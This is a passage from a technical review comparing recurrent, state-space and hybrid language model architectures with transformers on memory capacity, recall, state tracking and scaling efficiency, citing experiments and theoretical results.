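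Raw capacity overstates what the layer can retrieve, however, because the layer can only read its state linearly. All 512 channels share the same 16 read-out coefficients, so the state works like a table with 16-dimensional keys, and 32 such keys can't all be orthogonal. A rough estimate suggests that the resulting overlap is tolerable. If the keys are random vectors of length 1 and nothing decays, a query scores 1 with its own key and typically about 0.25, positive or negative, with each of the other 31. The highest of those 31 scores is usually around 0.5, so the right value still stands out.

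A fixed-size state cannot store all of a long enough text. Mamba-130m's state consists of 589,824 numbers, or about 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 15.6 bits, so no training method could make the model store more than about 600,000 such tokens.

In practice, failures begin much earlier. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. In another experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually. A Mamba model of this size has ample room in its state for a few hundred letters, so it probably failed because it had not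 learned a copying procedure that works at any length.

Pretrained models show the same pattern. Pythia-410M beat Mamba-2.8B at copying passages of web text and at finding numbers in phone books of 70 or more entries, although the Mamba models generally predict text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. When the words were shuffled, even the largest Mamba copied no 300-token passage correctly. Three hundred random tokens contain fewer than 5,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the state's size, so this failure may not be a capacity limit, even though shuffled text is harder to compress.

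A trained model may be able to use only a small part of its state's raw capacity, and training may determine how much. A gap that grows with length is therefore weaker evidence for a hard limit than it first seems.

A similar problem affects a test in *Olmo Hybrid*. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a pure Gated DeltaNet to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. With 128 entries, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute the failure to the model's bounded state, but the whole list would fit into eight 16-bit numbers. The model evidently had trouble storing or addressing the entries separately.

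How much a model has to remember also depends on the order of the text. When Jelassi and colleagues put the key before the text to be searched, recurrent models trained on short texts worked perfectly on longer ones, because they could store the key and ignore everything that didn't match it. But Yarden and colleagues found that pretrained Mamba-2 models still did poorly on long phone books when the name came first, so ordinary training on text doesn't reliably teach this strategy.

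### Where recurrence should have the advantage

In state tracking, a model reads a series of changes and has to report the final state. For example, it might read a long list of swaps applied to a row of five objects, then report their final arrangement. Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits of memory are enough to store the current one. The hard part is carrying out a long chain of steps in the right order.

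A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel, so it can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. Tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class most theorists believe is larger. If they are right, any transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail at this task on some sufficiently long texts. A nonlinear recurrent network can do it with one layer by updating the order after each swap.

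Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that Mamba and its predecessor S4 are also confined to TC⁰. In their experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn the task, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one layer.

Mamba's update rule gives an intuition for the result. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB, so a model has to apply the swaps in the right order. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and the product of these factors is the same in any order. An update that also mixes the numbers with each other can depend on the order.

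DeltaNet's update does mix them. Suppose that two entries of the state are a and b, and the key is (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying by I − βkkᵀ then gives:

| β | New first entry | New second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| 2 | b | a |

DeltaNet originally kept β between 0 and 1, so it could average the two entries but not swap them. Allowing β up to 2 makes a swap possible without enlarging the state.

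*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much each kind of recurrence gains. The table shows whether each architecture can solve three increasingly difficult tasks on inputs of any length. The last task is to follow a path through a graph in which each point has at most one outgoing link and the links come in sorted order. Every "no" depends on an unproven but widely held conjecture.

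| Architecture | Track five swapped objects | Multiply a series of 3 × 3 matrices | Follow a path through a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | No | No | No |
| Permutation-diagonal models, which move entries of the state around and rescale them | Yes | No | No |
| RWKV-7, and DeltaNet with β up to 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nonlinear recurrent networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Making a model more expressive can slow its training. With linear updates, a computer can multiply the matrices for steps 1 and 2 while it multiplies those for steps 3 and 4, then combine the results, so 1,000 steps take about ten rounds. Nonlinear updates generally can't be combined this way. RWKV-7 and DeltaNet are more expressive than transformers and nearly as easy to run in parallel.

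Experiments mostly agree with the theory. After training on series of up to 100 matrices, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet were nearly perfect at that length and lost only a little accuracy on longer series. Mamba and the transformer did much worse. On the graph task, every model did well at the sizes it had trained on, but only the nonlinear network did well on larger graphs. But all the models used the same learning rate, and Mamba is unusually sensitive to it, so its poor results may be partly due to tuning.

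In practice, transformers are at less of a disadvantage than the table suggests. The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and a transformer can often handle a limited number of steps. Wen and colleagues also prove that a transformer can imitate a recurrent network of constant size if it writes out intermediate steps, though it may need many more of them.

State tracking doesn't cleanly separate transformers from recurrent models, since Mamba shares the transformers' limitation. After hundreds of swaps, the vectors of an RWKV-7 could represent the arrangement while those of a Mamba and a transformer fail to. The Qwen3.5 hybrids use Gated DeltaNet without the extended range of β, so researchers have not shown that these hybrids have this ability.

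Some tasks need both skills. Merrill, Li and colleagues gave models a list of bits and five pointers into it, repeatedly swapped the pointers, and asked for the bit at the first pointer. They prove that a hybrid can solve this task for inputs of any length but that neither attention nor recurrence can alone. Their trained hybrid stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the pure models got worse as the task grew. Without the extended range of β, the hybrid fell to 57%, not far above chance. The proof for transformers relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives similar lower bounds for a related setting without such a conjecture.

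### Learning rate, training length and prompt order

The failures far below the capacity limit may be partly due to training. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested this on associative recall with more than 3,000 training runs. Attention worked well over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates and close to their best at only a few. An earlier study had concluded that a recurrent model needs a width roughly equal to the length of the text, but it used a coarser set of learning rates and could easily have missed those few. A well-tuned Mamba with two layers solved the task on texts much longer than its width.

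Their conclusion that the two families differ mainly in how they train, rather than in expressive power, goes too far given the theorems on copying and state tracking. Some of their own results also fit a memory limit. Hyena still lagged behind attention at small widths after careful tuning, and recurrent models improved with width, which enlarges their state.

The evidence on longer training varies by task. State-space models' lower scores on MMLU seem to be at least partly due to training, since much longer training reduces the gap. But when Waleffe and colleagues (2024) trained state-space models and transformers of the same size on the same data, Mamba and Mamba-2 were significantly worse than the transformer at finding a number in a phone book of about 1,000 tokens, as Wen and colleagues note.

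Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, tested whether models fail because they don't know what to store. They presented the text and the question twice, so that the model knew the question when it reread the text. This repetition raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks that required finding information in a text, without changing the weights or enlarging the state.

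That seems to show that the state was already large enough, but their results for three 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same tokens in the same order make this less certain. Based is the linear-attention model from the small recall experiments.

| Model | 10 billion training tokens: read once / twice | 50 billion training tokens: read once / twice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.5 / 51.1 | 47.8 / 57.8 |
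| Based | 31.8 / 44.2 | 40.3 / 51.8 |
| Mamba | 25.1 / 38.2 | 34.7 / 46.5 |
| Transformer's lead over Mamba | 17.4 / 12.9 | 13.1 / 11.3 |

After 50 billion tokens, repetition raised Mamba's score by 11.8 points, but it also raised the transformer's by 10, even though the transformer stores everything the first time. Most of Mamba's gain may therefore be unrelated to its memory. The transformer's lead over Mamba is the better measure, and repetition reduced it by only 1.8 points.

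Training on five times as much text reduced the transformer's lead from 17.4 to 13.1 points, which suggests that training accounts for part of the gap. But the gap may not close at this rate. A 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba trained on 300 billion tokens still scored 5 points lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on 50 billion.

### Converting a trained transformer

A transformer's weights already encode useful features and ways of retrieving information, so a recurrent model that starts with copies of them has less to learn. If recurrent models lag only because they have trouble learning these features and retrieval methods, converting a transformer this way should remove most of the gap.

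Training nearly closes the gap for hybrids. To convert Qwen3 models into hybrids, Chattopadhyay and colleagues copied the weights of the replaced attention layers into the new recurrent layers, trained each new layer to imitate the one it replaced, and then trained the whole model to predict text. The 8-billion-parameter version needed fewer than 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 36 trillion used to train the original. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than the original on reasoning tests. That gain came mostly from the additional training, since the original transformer scored within about 1% of the hybrid after the same training.

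The remaining attention layers could do all the exact retrieval, and the researchers chose to replace the layers that were easiest to convert. The result therefore shows that a large transformer can do without much of its attention, but not that recurrence can replace attention entirely.

Conversions that remove all attention are a stricter test, and the gap they leave depends on the task. When Bick and colleagues converted a Llama model to have no attention heads, it kept most of its MMLU score but lost nearly all of its ability to look up dictionary entries. The size of the state is again an unlikely cause, because a short dictionary contains so little information. The recurrent heads may be poorly suited to precise addressing, or they may need much longer training to learn it.

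Conversion also allows a fair comparison between recurrent layers, because the source model, data, settings and share of attention can all be the same. With these held constant, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that hybrids with Gated DeltaNet did better on long-context reasoning than hybrids with Mamba-2. Gated KalmaNet, a layer that fits its state to the past more precisely by solving a regression problem, did better than both. All three kinds of hybrid beat one with sliding-window attention by at least 5.5% in relative terms. This held even when the window's cache was two to four times as large as the recurrent state, so which information a layer keeps can evidently matter more than how much it keeps.

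### Training both kinds on the same text

The most controlled evidence comes from Merrill, Li and colleagues, who trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNets and hybrids from scratch at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same data, optimizer settings and number of layers for each architecture. In the hybrids, every fourth layer used attention. The researchers also trained versions with Mamba-2. The table shows the average number of bits the largest models needed per byte of text on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tests, where lower is better.

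| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 0.669 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.72 |

A purely recurrent model slightly outperformed the transformer, and the type of recurrence mattered more than whether the model used recurrence or attention.

To compare how efficiently the architectures learn, the researchers fitted the loss to a formula:

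L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the difference was statistically clear. Taken at face value, these values imply that the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens than the transformer to reduce the last term to the same value.

They suggest that hybrids learn faster because hybrids can express more kinds of computation. But in one of their tests, restricting β to its original range barely changed how the models scaled, even though it should remove the ability to track swaps. This weakens their explanation, and they acknowledge that some other property of Gated DeltaNet may be responsible.

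The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid extends the comparison to a realistic scale. It matched the MMLU score of Olmo 3, a transformer with nearly the same training recipe, after 49% fewer tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the hybrid was 3 points behind at 4,000 tokens but 6 points ahead at 64,000 when both models used the same method to extend their context. This is a strong result for fixed-size states, but the recurrent layers replaced only sliding-window attention, which already limited three quarters of Olmo 3's layers to the last 4,096 tokens. Both models kept full attention in the remaining quarter.

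A purely recurrent architecture also did well in the largest of these studies. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-style transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent design with a matrix-valued state, in 672 runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Both architectures used the same data, tokenizer and training recipe. For a given amount of computation, xLSTM always reached a lower loss than the transformers.

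xLSTM seems to get most of that advantage because its layers need less computation than attention, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of the best model for each budget against its size, both architectures fell close to a single line, so they predicted text about equally well at equal size.

None of these losses measures recall separately. If one token in 50 required an exact lookup, and a recurrent model's loss on those tokens were 0.5 higher, its average loss would rise by only 0.01. A small advantage on the other tokens would hide that difference, which may explain how Mamba can predict text better than Pythia but copy it worse.

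### Other differences between published models

Two models with different architectures usually differ in other ways as well. The table lists the main ones and the comparisons that remove them.

| Difference | How it can mislead | Comparisons without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The models may learn different facts and features | Pythia and Mamba; the Olmo Hybrid and xLSTM scaling runs |
| Tokenizer | Vectors at the same position stand for different pieces of text | The same comparisons |
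| Depth | Corresponding stages have different layer numbers | The Olmo Hybrid scaling runs; RWKV-4-Raven-7B and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b |
| Optimizer settings | A poor learning rate can look like a missing ability | Recall experiments that tune each architecture separately |
| State size | A small memory can look like a weakness of recurrence in general | Tests that vary the state of one architecture |
| Distillation | A student can inherit its teacher's mechanisms | Models trained from scratch, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B |

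No study removes all six. Even identical optimizer settings, as in the Olmo Hybrid and xLSTM runs, may favor one architecture if recurrent models work well in a narrower range of learning rates. Fu and colleagues showed, using number features, that changing the optimizer can reverse a ranking.

State size is the hardest factor to isolate in large models because new designs usually change the update rule too. Mamba-2 has a larger state than Mamba, and on the tasks in *Just read twice* its 1.3-billion-parameter version averaged 46.7%, compared with 39.3% for the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba. Both models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The larger state is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the two models also decay the contents of their states differently.

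A small experiment in the same paper changed the state more directly, by training Based models with different state sizes to read two lists and name the element they shared. A model only has to remember the first list, since it can check each element of the second as it arrives. Accuracy was higher when the shorter list came first, and this advantage tended to be larger for models with smaller states. The lists came from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so recording which ones were in the first list takes at most 2,048 bits. State size can therefore affect recall even when the text contains much less information than the state could theoretically hold.
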